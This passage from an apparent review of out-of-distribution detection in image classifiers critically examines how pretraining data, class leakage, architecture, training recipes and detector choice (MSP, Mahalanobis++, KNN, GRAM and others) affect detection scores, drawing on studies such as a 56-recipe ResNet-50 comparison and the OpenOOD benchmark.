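Fort and colleagues take these results as evidence that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Testing this would require versions of each network without the pretraining. The table is equally consistent with their reading and with ViT and MLP-Mixer beating BiT by the same margin without ImageNet-21K.

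Increasing the number of parameters gave mixed results. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the larger BiT model beat the smaller one by 8.4 points when CIFAR-100 was the known data, but trailed it by 1.0 point when CIFAR-100 was the out-of-distribution data.

### When the unseen classes are in the pretraining data

CIFAR-10 includes cats, dogs, horses and ships. None of these is a CIFAR-100 class, so the ViT did not learn to recognise them during fine-tuning, but ImageNet-21K contains many labelled photographs of each. This overlap is called class leakage.

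Leakage can raise detection scores without making a network better at detecting new classes. Labelled pretraining gives cats their own region of feature space, and fine-tuning may leave much of that region intact. If so, a cat image lies far from every CIFAR-100 class, and the Mahalanobis distance flags it. A network pretrained without cats might place the same image among CIFAR-100's leopards and tigers. Part of the AUROC would therefore reflect earlier exposure to the OOD classes, which a deployed system would not have had for a truly new class.

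Another experiment by Fort and colleagues suggests that the pretrained features already separate the CIFAR-10 classes well. They trained a simple classifier on the ViT's features, adding one labelled image from each CIFAR-10 class, and AUROC rose to 98.7%, or 99.5% with ten images per class. But good general-purpose features might allow this even without leakage, and the experiment has no control network trained on the same number of images from other classes.

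Fort and colleagues also tested a ViT pretrained without labels, using DINO. They stopped fine-tuning the ViT pretrained with labels early so that its accuracy matched the DINO network's. The ViT pretrained with labels scored 93.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, against 88.8% for DINO, and led by 7.6 points with MSP. Leakage could explain this gap if labels make earlier exposure more useful, but labels could also improve the features in general. The amount of pretraining data may also differ. Fort and colleagues describe both networks as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but DINO's public checkpoints were pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

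Some test sets overlap with the pretraining data even more directly. Every transformer in *OODformer* (2021) was pretrained on ImageNet, and one of the paper's OOD sets for CIFAR consisted of resized ImageNet images. OpenOOD's SSB-hard set draws its 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, so pretraining on ImageNet-21K probably included labelled examples of most of them.

Zhang and colleagues forbid this kind of overlap when a method trains on outliers. They note that in the first OpenOOD release, some classes appeared in both the outlier training data and the test data, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. The same objection applies to labelled pretraining, but their rule doesn't cover it.

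Vaze and colleagues urged caution about ViT results. To avoid the problem in their own tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they started from weights learned on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet, which contains many bird species and several kinds of car and aircraft.

### The same architecture with and without ImageNet-21K

Five pairs of the checkpoints that De la Jara and colleagues tested share an architecture and size but differ in whether training included ImageNet-21K. DeiT3-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe. Mahalanobis++ rescales features to length one before computing the Mahalanobis distance. The table shows how many AUROC points the ImageNet-21K version gains over its counterpart, averaged over five OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and six for CIFAR-100.

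| Architecture | ImageNet-1K, MSP | ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis++ | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +4.8 | +5.1 | +8.5 | +13.4 |
| DeiT3-B | −1.5 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +6.0 |
| SwinV2-B | +5.2 | +2.3 | +3.6 | +10.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | +7.1 | +4.4 | +4.2 | +13.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | +6.1 | +3.6 | +3.7 | +10.6 |

The extra pretraining data helped in 19 of 20 cases. On CIFAR-100, the average gain with Mahalanobis++ was 10.8 points, about the size of the gain that made transformers look strong in 2021. The two ConvNeXt networks gained about as much as the transformers, so the benefit isn't specific to transformers. The older BiT networks may have lagged because of their particular design or training.

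These CIFAR-100 results come from frozen networks that never trained on CIFAR images, whereas Fort and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. De la Jara and colleagues also ran the comparison on CIFAR-10, but four of the five ImageNet-21K networks had twice as many images for fitting the detectors, so the CIFAR-100 comparison is cleaner.

Leakage affects both halves of the table. SSB-hard is one of the five OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, and the six for CIFAR-100 include CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Even the networks pretrained without ImageNet-21K had TinyImageNet's classes in their training data, because all of those classes belong to ImageNet-1K.

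But leakage on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is unlikely to account for the whole gain. ConvNeXt-B's mean AUROC across the six sets rose by 13.1 points. If it had improved only on those two sets, its AUROC on them would have had to rise by 39 points on average. The other four sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, so the extra data probably helped with at least some images unlike the labelled pretraining classes.

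### More parameters with the same data

The same checkpoints allow a rough test of the effect of model size. Each cell below gives the average AUROC on the ImageNet-1K benchmark for the small, middle and large members of a family.

| Family | Training data | MSP | KNN | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-S, B, L | ImageNet-1K | 83.6, 83.0, 82.7 | 81.4, 82.5, 84.0 | 86.5, 87.7, 88.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T, B, L | ImageNet-1K | 81.3, 81.5, 80.8 | 83.0, 85.7, 86.2 | 88.9, 89.0, 89.0 |
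| ResNet-50, 101, 152 | ImageNet-1K | 82.9, 80.4, 81.1 | 84.4, 87.2, 88.6 | 86.7, 90.9, 91.4 |
| ViT-S, B, L | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 84.4, 87.5, 89.6 | 86.9, 87.8, 89.7 | 91.6, 92.7, 94.1 |

Larger networks gave KNN higher scores in all four families. MSP improved only in the family with extra data, and in the other three it scored slightly lower on the largest network than on the smallest. Someone testing only MSP would conclude that size doesn't matter without more data, but with KNN they would find gains of two to four points. The ResNet comparison is the least reliable because ResNet-50 used a different version of the recipe from the two deeper networks.

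Pretraining data could also matter more than model size. A ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet-21K has roughly a quarter as many parameters as a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, but it beat the ViT-B by 1.7 points with MSP and by about four points with KNN and Mahalanobis++.

### CLIP and DINOv2

Foundation models are networks pretrained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. CLIP learns to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with class names, without training on ImageNet labels. DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images, so it needs an added classification layer. Zhang and colleagues compared both with a supervised ImageNet-1K classifier. All three models used a ViT-B backbone, and the detectors were MSP and the maximum logit.

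DINOv2 was better than the supervised network at classification and on every detection test. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues think detectors designed for CLIP might do better.

De la Jara and colleagues also found that DINOv2 performed well, with an MSP AUROC of 88.2% on ImageNet-1K against 82.7% for a ViT-B trained only on that dataset. CLIP reached only about 68%. They used an added classification layer for CLIP instead of class names, which may explain why it looks so much worse here. Using the relative Mahalanobis distance instead of MSP raised CLIP's AUROC to about 80%, so its result also depends heavily on the detector.

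Their list includes the same pretrained CLIP ViT-B twice, loaded from different software libraries. With Mahalanobis++, the two copies scored 69.4% and 66.2%, presumably because the libraries preprocess inputs differently or return different features. This 3.2-point gap is larger than many published gains.

The DINOv2 comparison keeps architecture and size roughly fixed but changes both the training objective and the data. Leakage is possible here too, because DINOv2's pretraining data includes the ImageNet-21K images, though without their labels.

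### Why one distance fails on some strong networks

A detector's performance depends on more than architecture and pretraining data. Müller and Hein applied the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and tested them on NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set. FPR95 was 31.3% for a ViT-B trained with the augreg recipe and 58.2% for a SwinV2-B. The SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%.

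They trace the failure to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, their squared length averages

tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²

and in high dimensions it should stay close to that average. For 1,024 independent features with mean zero and variance one, the typical length is 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. SwinV2-B's features vary in length far more than the fitted Gaussians predict, both within classes and between them.

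On this network, images with long feature vectors get large Mahalanobis distances whether or not they are in-distribution. Many OOD images have short vectors, so they get small distances and are mistaken for in-distribution images. Plain black or single-colour images can also be missed because they tend to produce weak activations.

A comparison of two ViT-B networks, DeiT3-B and the augreg ViT-B, suggests that the training recipe is a cause, since both learned from ImageNet-21K. Müller and Hein measured how far the spread of each class departs from the shared covariance matrix, where zero means perfect agreement. DeiT3-B scored 0.24 and the augreg network 0.05, while SwinV2-B scored 0.26. Rescaling features to length one lowered the score to 0.15 for DeiT3-B and 0.12 for SwinV2-B, but didn't change it for the augreg network.

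Rescaling also seems to remove most of the gap in detection. With Mahalanobis++, De la Jara and colleagues found an average FPR95 over five OOD sets of 26.9% for a similar SwinV2-B and 27.8% for an augreg ViT-B. Their four main detectors were Mahalanobis++, the relative Mahalanobis distance, KNN and X-Mahalanobis, which combines features from several layers. Across these four, FPR95 varied by 14 points on the SwinV2-B and 28 on the ViT-B. The 27-point gap between backbones that Müller and Hein found for one detector is about as large as the 28-point range across detectors on the ViT-B, although the test sets differ.

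### Backbone differences against detector differences

Of the 42 checkpoints, 33 were trained as ImageNet classifiers, a group that excludes CLIP and other networks trained without class labels. The table shows how widely each detector's AUROC varied across those 33 on the ImageNet-1K benchmark.

| Detector | Lowest AUROC (%) | Highest AUROC (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.4 | 90.1 | 9.7 |
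| KNN | 77.0 | 91.0 | 14.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 83.3 | 94.1 | 10.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 81.9 | 93.8 | 11.9 |

On a single backbone, the best and worst of these four detectors were typically 5.6 points apart. Comparing that range with the range across all 33 backbones exaggerates the importance of the backbone, because the extremes of 33 values usually lie further apart than the extremes of four. The standard deviation across backbones, which is a fairer measure, was 3.1 points for MSP and 2.5 for Mahalanobis++. Switching from MSP to Mahalanobis++ gained 5.6 points on average, so choosing a good detector over a weak one mattered more than a typical difference between backbones.

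In OpenOOD v1.5, 19 post-hoc detectors tested on an ImageNet ResNet-50 had near-OOD AUROCs from 49.7% to 78.2%, but 15 of them were within about seven points of one another.

Small differences between leading detectors are much less stable. Mahalanobis++ beat MSP on all 33 classifiers, by 1.8 to 10.5 points, but against the relative Mahalanobis distance it won on 20, tied on two and lost on 11. A test of Mahalanobis++ and the relative Mahalanobis distance on a single network could therefore easily favor either one.

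De la Jara and colleagues' detector shows the same dependence. A small model learns to predict how a familiar image's features change from one layer to the next, and large prediction errors suggest an unfamiliar image. Combined with KNN, this signal lowered average FPR95 by 21.0 points on DeiT3-B and 10.5 on the augreg ViT-B, but raised it by 0.8 on Swin-B.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank detectors separately within each network, so their study is more about these interactions than about which backbone detects best. On VGG-13, a small convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit led on near-OOD data, while scores based on feature geometry led on less familiar OOD images. On the pretrained ViT, most of the leading scores measured what is lost when an image's features are compressed to the main directions of the training data.

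They connect this to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to cluster around their average while the class averages line up with the classifier's weights. A measure of misalignment between the averages and weights was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViT. Architecture alone doesn't explain the gap, because in a separate set of 47 ImageNet networks, every family, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, had a median between 0.51 and 0.89.

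The geometry can help to choose a detector, but only when a rule learned on one network is applied to a closely related one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model on VGG-13 results to recommend a shortlist of detectors from measurements of the geometry. On ResNet-18, the best detector on the model's shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest fixed choice and the best available detector. On the ViTs, random shortlists of the same size did better than the model's.

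They also measured how much using one detector for a whole family of ImageNet networks worsens detection. Their metric, AUGRC, reflects how often a detector accepts inputs it should reject, averaged over all thresholds. On average, the best single detector's AUGRC was 0.9 thousandths worse than that of each network's own best detector for six ConvNeXts, and 1.1 thousandths worse for eight ViT-B and DeiT models. The gap was 4.9 thousandths for 16 ResNet-50s that shared an architecture but used different training recipes. It was larger partly because different detectors worked best on near-OOD and far-OOD data for the ResNet-50s, while Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for both in the other two families.

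## Classification accuracy and detection across 56 training recipes

When Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training of a ResNet-50, networks with almost the same accuracy differed by more than ten AUROC points in OOD detection. Comparing methods on equally accurate networks is therefore not enough to correct for differences in training. Several large surveys find that accuracy and detection tend to rise together, but most of them mix architectures, datasets or pretraining.

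### Evidence that better classifiers detect better

Vaze and colleagues trained the softmax baseline, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the standard open-set benchmarks. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. A correlation of 1 would mean that every result fell on a rising straight line.

That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell apart from unseen digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Pooling them would produce a strong correlation even if, within each dataset, the better classifiers were no better at detection.

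The step-by-step retraining of the TinyImageNet baseline is a fairer test because the dataset stays the same. Accuracy and AUROC rose together, but the AUROC gain per point of accuracy varied widely. It was about 0.4 points with the move to 200 epochs and a cosine schedule, and about 2.7 points with label smoothing. Label smoothing probably helped detection in some way that accuracy doesn't measure.

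On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues compared several families of architecture, including VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and ViT. The correlation between classification accuracy and detection was 0.88 for unseen classes that resemble the known ones and 0.63 for easier ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00 respectively. Networks in one family differ largely in depth, so this is good evidence that deeper ResNets are better at both tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether detection also improves when a new training recipe makes the same ResNet more accurate.

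They also give a theoretical reason to expect the link. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Vaze and colleagues therefore expect networks with fewer test errors to be better calibrated and to give low confidence to images they can't classify, including images from unseen classes.

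The last step is the weakest, because calibration concerns only images of known classes. A perfectly calibrated network could still be confident about an unseen species. More accurate networks aren't always better calibrated either. The TorchVision 2 network was the most accurate of the 56 that Krumpl and colleagues tested, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 41.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the standard network. Its recipe includes label smoothing and blended labels, which mean that a calibrated classifier no longer has the lowest loss.

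### A survey of 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 public classifiers, mostly with the softmax score. They built a separate test for each network from ImageNet-21K classes that it should not recognise. The procedure has three steps:

1. Average the network's confidence over 150 images of each unseen class. A high average means that the class is hard for this network to detect.
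2. Sort the classes by that average and take groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes at 11 levels of difficulty.
3. Measure AUROC at each level with 50 new images per class.

The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. Rank correlation uses only the order of the networks on each measure. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level of difficulty.

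Part of that fall is a statistical effect, since correlations usually shrink when one variable covers a narrower range. But Galil and colleagues also measured how well each network's confidence separates its correct predictions from its mistakes. The correlation of this measure with OOD detection rose from 0.4–0.5 across all the networks to 0.54–0.77 in the same top fifth. Among strong classifiers, it therefore predicted detection better than accuracy did.

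These correlations combine differences in architecture, size, pretraining and recipe, so Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training choice. Knowledge distillation helped most at the harder levels, while ImageNet-21K pretraining helped most at the easier ones. The pretraining result is hard to interpret because the OOD classes also come from ImageNet-21K.

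### How misclassified images contribute to the correlation

*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) found a simpler reason why accuracy and detection rise and fall together. Some detectors give low scores to familiar images that the network misclassifies, and so mistake them for OOD images. A more accurate network misclassifies fewer familiar images, so its AUROC rises even if the detector is no better at recognising unfamiliar ones.

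If the network classifies a share a of familiar images correctly, then

AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_incorrect

The first term compares correctly classified familiar images with OOD images, and the second compares misclassified familiar images with OOD images. If the two AUROCs are 90% and 50%, a network with 95% accuracy has an overall AUROC of 88% and one with 60% accuracy has 74%, a 14-point gap due entirely to the difference in accuracy.

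Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied this by training classifiers on wrong labels. They used three architectures and 22 versions of the labels for images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and shopping websites. With three seeds and two checkpoints per run, that made 396 classifiers, on which they tested 20 detectors. MSP's AUROC correlated most strongly with classifier accuracy. However, its median AUROC for separating misclassified familiar images from OOD images was about 50%, no better than chance. On that task, every detector's AUROC had little or no correlation with accuracy.

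The 56-recipe study shows how much the effect depends on the detector. The last column below gives the formula's result for the study's average scores.

| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified vs OOD (%) | AUROC, misclassified vs OOD (%) | Gain from 10 more points of accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | +2.3 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | +0.5 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 0.0 |

A training recipe that adds ten points of accuracy would therefore raise MSP's score by about two points without improving either kind of comparison. The same recipe would not raise GRAM's score. That difference could look like an advantage of MSP or a sign that the recipe suits MSP.

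Misclassified images are only part of the explanation. Krumpl and colleagues computed AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified images, and found that the two sets of scores followed much the same pattern across recipes, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Recipes must therefore also change how well detectors separate each group from OOD images.

Label noise gives another reason not to rely on accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared human labelling errors with the same number of random errors and found similar accuracy but different detection scores. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of its labels wrong, the energy score's best AUROC was 73.7% with human errors and 67.4% with random ones, while GRAM's was 76.3% with human errors and 82.6% with random ones. These figures come from the best architecture, seed and checkpoint for each detector, so they overstate typical performance.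 They still show that the type of labelling error can help one detector and hurt another when accuracy is similar.

### Reports of a negative relation

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, report that accuracy and detection rise together on small datasets but move in opposite directions on large ones. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because they state the result in one sentence and the accompanying graph compares only a few training methods.

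Even their CIFAR-10 results don't show a clear positive relation between accuracy and detection. With the maximum logit as the score, ordinary cross-entropy training gave the highest accuracy of three training methods, 95.5%, and the lowest average AUROC, 94.4%. ARPL+CS reached 91.0% accuracy and 95.1% AUROC. Outlier Exposure, which trains on extra outlier images, reached 94.2% accuracy and 98.6% AUROC. These last two methods aim to improve detection directly, so their AUROC needn't rise with accuracy.

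Their MixUp experiment is more informative because it keeps the network, the dataset and the main training settings fixed. MixUp raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81%, but it lowered average AUROC over six OOD test sets by 5.6 points with MSP, 7.8 with the maximum logit and 11.1 with energy. Each result is an average over five runs.

Wang and colleagues say that MixUp worsens both OOD detection and open-set recognition. But with MixUp, the maximum logit's average on the four open-set benchmarks rose slightly, from 90.3% to 90.7%. Detection got worse only on images from other datasets. Whether extra accuracy appears to help or hurt detection can therefore depend on what counts as OOD.

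### One architecture, 56 recipes

Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and training dataset the same, which removed two of the main confounders. All 56 networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and none was trained specifically for OOD detection.

| Group | Number of networks | What distinguishes the training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | The original ResNet-50 recipe |
| Adversarial training | 15 | Images altered slightly to fool the network |
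| Augmentation | 22 | Distorted, blended or restyled images |
| Contrastive and self-supervised | 7 | Features learned by comparing images, mostly without labels |
| Improved recipes | 10 | Several changes at once to raise accuracy |
| Random filters | 1 | Some convolutional filters left at random values |

They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network and tested each combination on eight OOD sets. Two sets are near-OOD, three are far-OOD, and two are what they call extreme-OOD (MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing). The last contains synthetic images such as those from a failing sensor. As with ReAct, they tuned every adjustable detector separately for each network, using validation images from inside and outside ImageNet.

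AUROC tended to rise with classification accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38) and to fall slightly above it (−0.082). The correlation across all networks was only 0.04, so neither trend is visible in it.

### What lies behind the rise and the fall

The rise comes largely from adversarial training. Allowing larger alterations to the training images makes these networks less accurate and worse at detection. In one series, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2% and average AUROC from 88.9% to 74.5% as the permitted alteration grew. The altered images may have caused each drop separately. Among the other 14 networks below the baseline, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about 0.3.

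The correlation of −0.082 makes the decline above the baseline look negligible, partly because of how Krumpl and colleagues calculated it. They report a p-value far below 0.001, which a correlation this weak can reach only with well over a thousand data points, so they seem to have treated every combination of network, detector and test set as a separate point. Detectors and test sets add a lot of variation unrelated to accuracy, which weakens the correlation.

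Using one average AUROC per network instead gives a rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC of about −0.54 for the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline. The 15 networks with accuracy between 76.2% and 78.2% average 86.9% AUROC, excluding one at 78.18%, and the nine above 79% average 82.0%, which is 4.9 points lower.

But this decline comes mainly from differences between families of recipes, and accuracy itself explains little of it. All nine networks above 79% belong to the group of improved recipes, which change several parts of training at once. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection is about −0.16 within that group of ten, and about −0.07 among the 15 augmentation networks above the baseline. As the earlier comparison of MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 showed, heavy regularisation can compress the features that detectors use.

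The same is true of individual networks. The first six recipes below have accuracies within 0.3 points of each other. Names beginning with "timm" refer to recipes from a widely used library of image models.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 |
| timm A3 | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
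| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |

AugMix's AUROC is 10.7 points higher than that of supervised contrastive training, and the two most accurate networks in the table differ by nine AUROC points. A much less accurate classifier can also be better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A network trained only on restyled images had 60.2% accuracy and an average AUROC of 84.7%, while TorchVision 2 had 80.9% accuracy and an average AUROC of 74.3%.

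The shape of the curve also depends on the detector. As accuracy approaches the baseline, MSP and GEN (which scores the spread of the softmax probabilities) improve steeply, while KNN improves modestly. Above the baseline, SCALE and ReAct decline sharply, while GEN and GRAM barely change.

### How much of the variation comes from the pairing

Krumpl and colleagues used analysis of variance to see which choices matter most. This method squares each score's difference from the overall average and divides the total among the factors that might explain it.

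A main effect is a difference that remains after averaging over the other factors. If one detector scores 90% and 80% on two recipes, and another scores 80% and 70%, the first leads by ten points on both. There is a main effect of detector and a main effect of recipe, but no interaction. If the second detector instead scores 80% and 90%, both detectors average 85% and so do both recipes. There are no main effects, so all the variation is in the interaction, and the better detector depends on the recipe.

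The table gives each factor's share of the variance in the 9,408 scores. An interaction with many combinations will account for some variance by chance, so the last column estimates how much of each share would be expected from unexplained variation alone.

| Source of variation | Share (%) | Share expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set category | 34.22 | under 0.1 |
| Recipe and detector together (interaction) | 21.05 | 2.5 |
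| Recipe | 9.69 | 0.1 |
| Detector | 7.08 | under 0.1 |
| Detector and category together | 5.30 | 0.1 |
| Recipe and category together | 3.39 | 0.4 |
| All three together | 8.66 | 7.5 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 | |

The category of OOD images affects detection performance most, as expected, since near-OOD images are much harder to detect than digits. The interaction between training recipe and detector has the next largest effect. It is larger than the main effects of recipe and detector combined, even after subtracting the share expected by chance. Detection performance therefore depends more on the combination of recipe and detector than on either alone.

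The three-way interaction is much less impressive because chance would produce most of its 8.66%, although Krumpl and colleagues describe it as non-trivial. These data give little reason to think that each pairing of recipe and detector has its own pattern across the four categories.

When they left out near-OOD images, the recipe-detector interaction rose to 33.4% of the variance. They suggest that near-OOD images had partly hidden the interaction, because all detectors struggle on them. But most of the increase occurs because the difference between test categories almost disappears without those images, so everything else becomes a larger share of a smaller total. If the test-category effect is left out of both totals, the interaction rises from 32% to about 36%.

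The percentages also depend on which recipes and detectors the researchers chose. Including fewer adversarially trained networks could change the share attributed to the recipe, and leaving out weak detectors could reduce the share attributed to the detector. The finding that the pairing of recipe and detector matters should hold in other studies more reliably than the figure of 21%.

Galil and colleagues also found that a method's effect on detection depended on the network, in their case across 525 networks. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit made detection worse on most of them but improved it by 10.6% on a large ViT, and that pairing was the best in the survey. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before scoring it, also helped some networks and harmed others. Because those networks differ in architecture as well as training, the ResNet-50 results are better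 evidence that training alone can change whether a method helps.

### Which detectors hold up across recipes

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged each detector's ranks over all 56 networks. SCALE did best, with a mean rank of 5.15 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.08 to 6.22. NNGuide, ASH and fDBD followed. NNGuide combines the classifier's output with a nearest-neighbour comparison, and fDBD measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries between classes. GRAM, from 2020, had a mean rank of 6.54 and a narrower interval, from 5.84 to 7.24. MSP was among the lower-ranked detectors.

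Even the leading detector was typically far from first, with a mean rank of about five, so other detectors may have done better on many recipes. A test for consistent differences between the detectors was highly significant. Its χ² of 467.97 implies an average rank correlation of about 0.41 between the detector orders on pairs of recipes. The ranking on one network therefore helps predict the ranking on another, but not reliably.

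ReAct and SCALE perform close to their best on the original ResNet-50. Researchers developed both detectors largely on networks trained in the standard way, and other recipes can change the activation patterns these detectors rely on. Krumpl and colleagues call such detectors specialists.

fDBD and GRAM depend less on the size of individual activations. Averaged over the other recipes, fDBD scores 2.2 points below its result on the original network, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and GRAM scores 1.7 points below, with a standard deviation of 3.2. They are steadier than ReAct and SCALE while still ranking among the better detectors.

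Although SCALE is not the steadiest detector, it still has the best mean rank and is a reasonable choice for a network trained with the standard recipe. For a heavily regularised network, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance. Testing the shortlisted detectors on the actual network would be safer, if suitable OOD images are available.

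The mean ranks give every recipe equal weight. Fifteen of the 56 networks come from adversarial training, so the order might change for a team that never uses it and ranks on only the other 41.

GRAM's performance may also vary more across architectures than across training recipes. It had the best overall results in the label-noise study, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got those results with a ResNet-18. On MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer, GRAM often scored below 50%, worse than random guessing.

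### Limits of the 56-recipe study

Each recipe has only one checkpoint, so if a detector does badly on the MixUp network, the cause could be MixUp or a quirk of that training run. The analysis of variance can't separate the two, because its unexplained variation comes from differences between test sets in the same category, such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its p-values therefore don't show whether the results would hold after retraining with new seeds.

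Four of the adversarial-training networks allow a rough check on how much results vary by chance, because they used no alterations or extremely small ones and so have almost identical recipes. Their average AUROCs are 88.9%, 88.5%, 88.4% and 88.9%, which suggests that chance moves a network's average by around half a point, far less than the ten-point gaps between some recipes. But averaging over 21 detectors can hide larger swings in individual ones, and the interaction depends on individual detectors' results, so some of the interaction's 21% could still come from chance differences between training runs.

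There are probably only 55 different networks. The entries for StyleAugment and one of the networks trained on restyled images have the same accuracy and calibration error, and their average AUROCs differ by 0.01 points, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint. This hardly affects the conclusions, and the small difference in AUROC shows that the measurements are repeatable.

The improved recipes differ from the baseline in training length, augmentation, loss and regularisation, so their lower AUROC can't be attributed to any one of these. The study is strong evidence that the training recipe affects detection, but much weaker evidence about which changes are responsible.

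The main experiment covers only ResNet-50, but Krumpl and colleagues also ran a smaller check on four ViT-B networks trained only on ImageNet. These networks were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance still worked fairly well, while detectors that edit activations got much worse. This agrees with the OpenOOD results for transformers. But four networks, each with its own recipe, are too few to show whether detection rises and then falls with accuracy, or to separate the effect of the transformer architecture from that of its training.

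### Why adjusting for accuracy can mislead

When a new training-time method produces a more accurate network than its baseline, adjusting for the difference in accuracy can give the wrong answer. This applies both to comparing the method with an equally accurate baseline and to using regression to estimate the gain in detection at a fixed accuracy.

The method may work partly by making the classifier more accurate. Accuracy is then a mediator, meaning a step on the path from the method to better detection. Suppose a method raises accuracy by α points, each point of accuracy adds β points of AUROC, and the method adds another τ points in other ways. Then

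total gain = τ + αβ

If α is 4, β is 0.5 and τ is 1, the method improves AUROC by three points. Two of those points come through better classification, so comparing networks at equal accuracy leaves a gain of one. That smaller figure is useful for understanding how the method works, but the full three points matter to a team deciding whether to use it.

Adjusting for accuracy could make knowledge distillation look less useful for detection than it is. Galil and colleagues found that distillation improved detection in matched pairs of networks, and it often improves accuracy too.

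Matching on accuracy can also make the comparison less fair. If a method raises accuracy, a baseline can match it only through some other change, such as more augmentation or a longer schedule, which may itself affect detection. In the 56-recipe study, the 90-epoch PixMix network is about as accurate as the supervised contrastive and AutoAugment networks, but its AUROC is nine points higher than the first and 1.5 points lower than the second, so matching on accuracy doesn't settle which baseline to use.

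Regression has the same weakness because it would need to assume that a point of accuracy changes AUROC by a similar amount however the network gained that point. On TinyImageNet, the change per point was about seven times as large for label smoothing as for the longer cosine schedule. Above the ResNet-50 baseline, an adjustment based on the overall trend would treat higher accuracy as a disadvantage and raise the scores of the most accurate networks.

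Scoring only correctly classified images doesn't fully solve the problem either. It removes the direct penalty for mistakes, but each network then has a different set of familiar images. A more accurate network is tested on some difficult images that a weaker one misclassifies, so its test may be harder. Using only the images that both networks classify correctly would avoid this, but would leave out the difficult images on which detectors are most likely to fail.

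## Which gains survive a common benchmark protocol

If researchers train every method under the same protocol, they don't have to adjust for accuracy afterwards. Zhang and colleagues came close to using a single protocol in OpenOOD v1.5. On CIFAR-10, two training-time methods beat the softmax baseline by more than four AUROC points, while two others did not improve on it. On ImageNet, post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary network did better than methods that change the training to improve detection.

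### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves open

More than 100 papers in six years had left it unclear which approaches work because their test set-ups were so inconsistent, according to *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the site that hosts OpenOOD's leaderboards. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) began to standardise these set-ups, but its results came from a single training run per method. The later release uses three runs, except on the full ImageNet.

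| | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone for training-time methods | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Training | 100 epochs by default | Official checkpoint, or 30 further epochs from the torchvision network |
| Runs per method | 3 | 1 |
| Data for tuning detectors | Separate validation images | Separate validation images |
| Method-specific settings | Official ones where possible | Official ones where possible |

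When a method has official hyperparameters, the benchmark uses them instead of its defaults. This is reasonable, since a new loss may need its own learning rate, but it means the training recipe can change along with the method. The benchmark has one plain network per dataset rather than one for each method's settings, so its results don't show how much those settings contribute.

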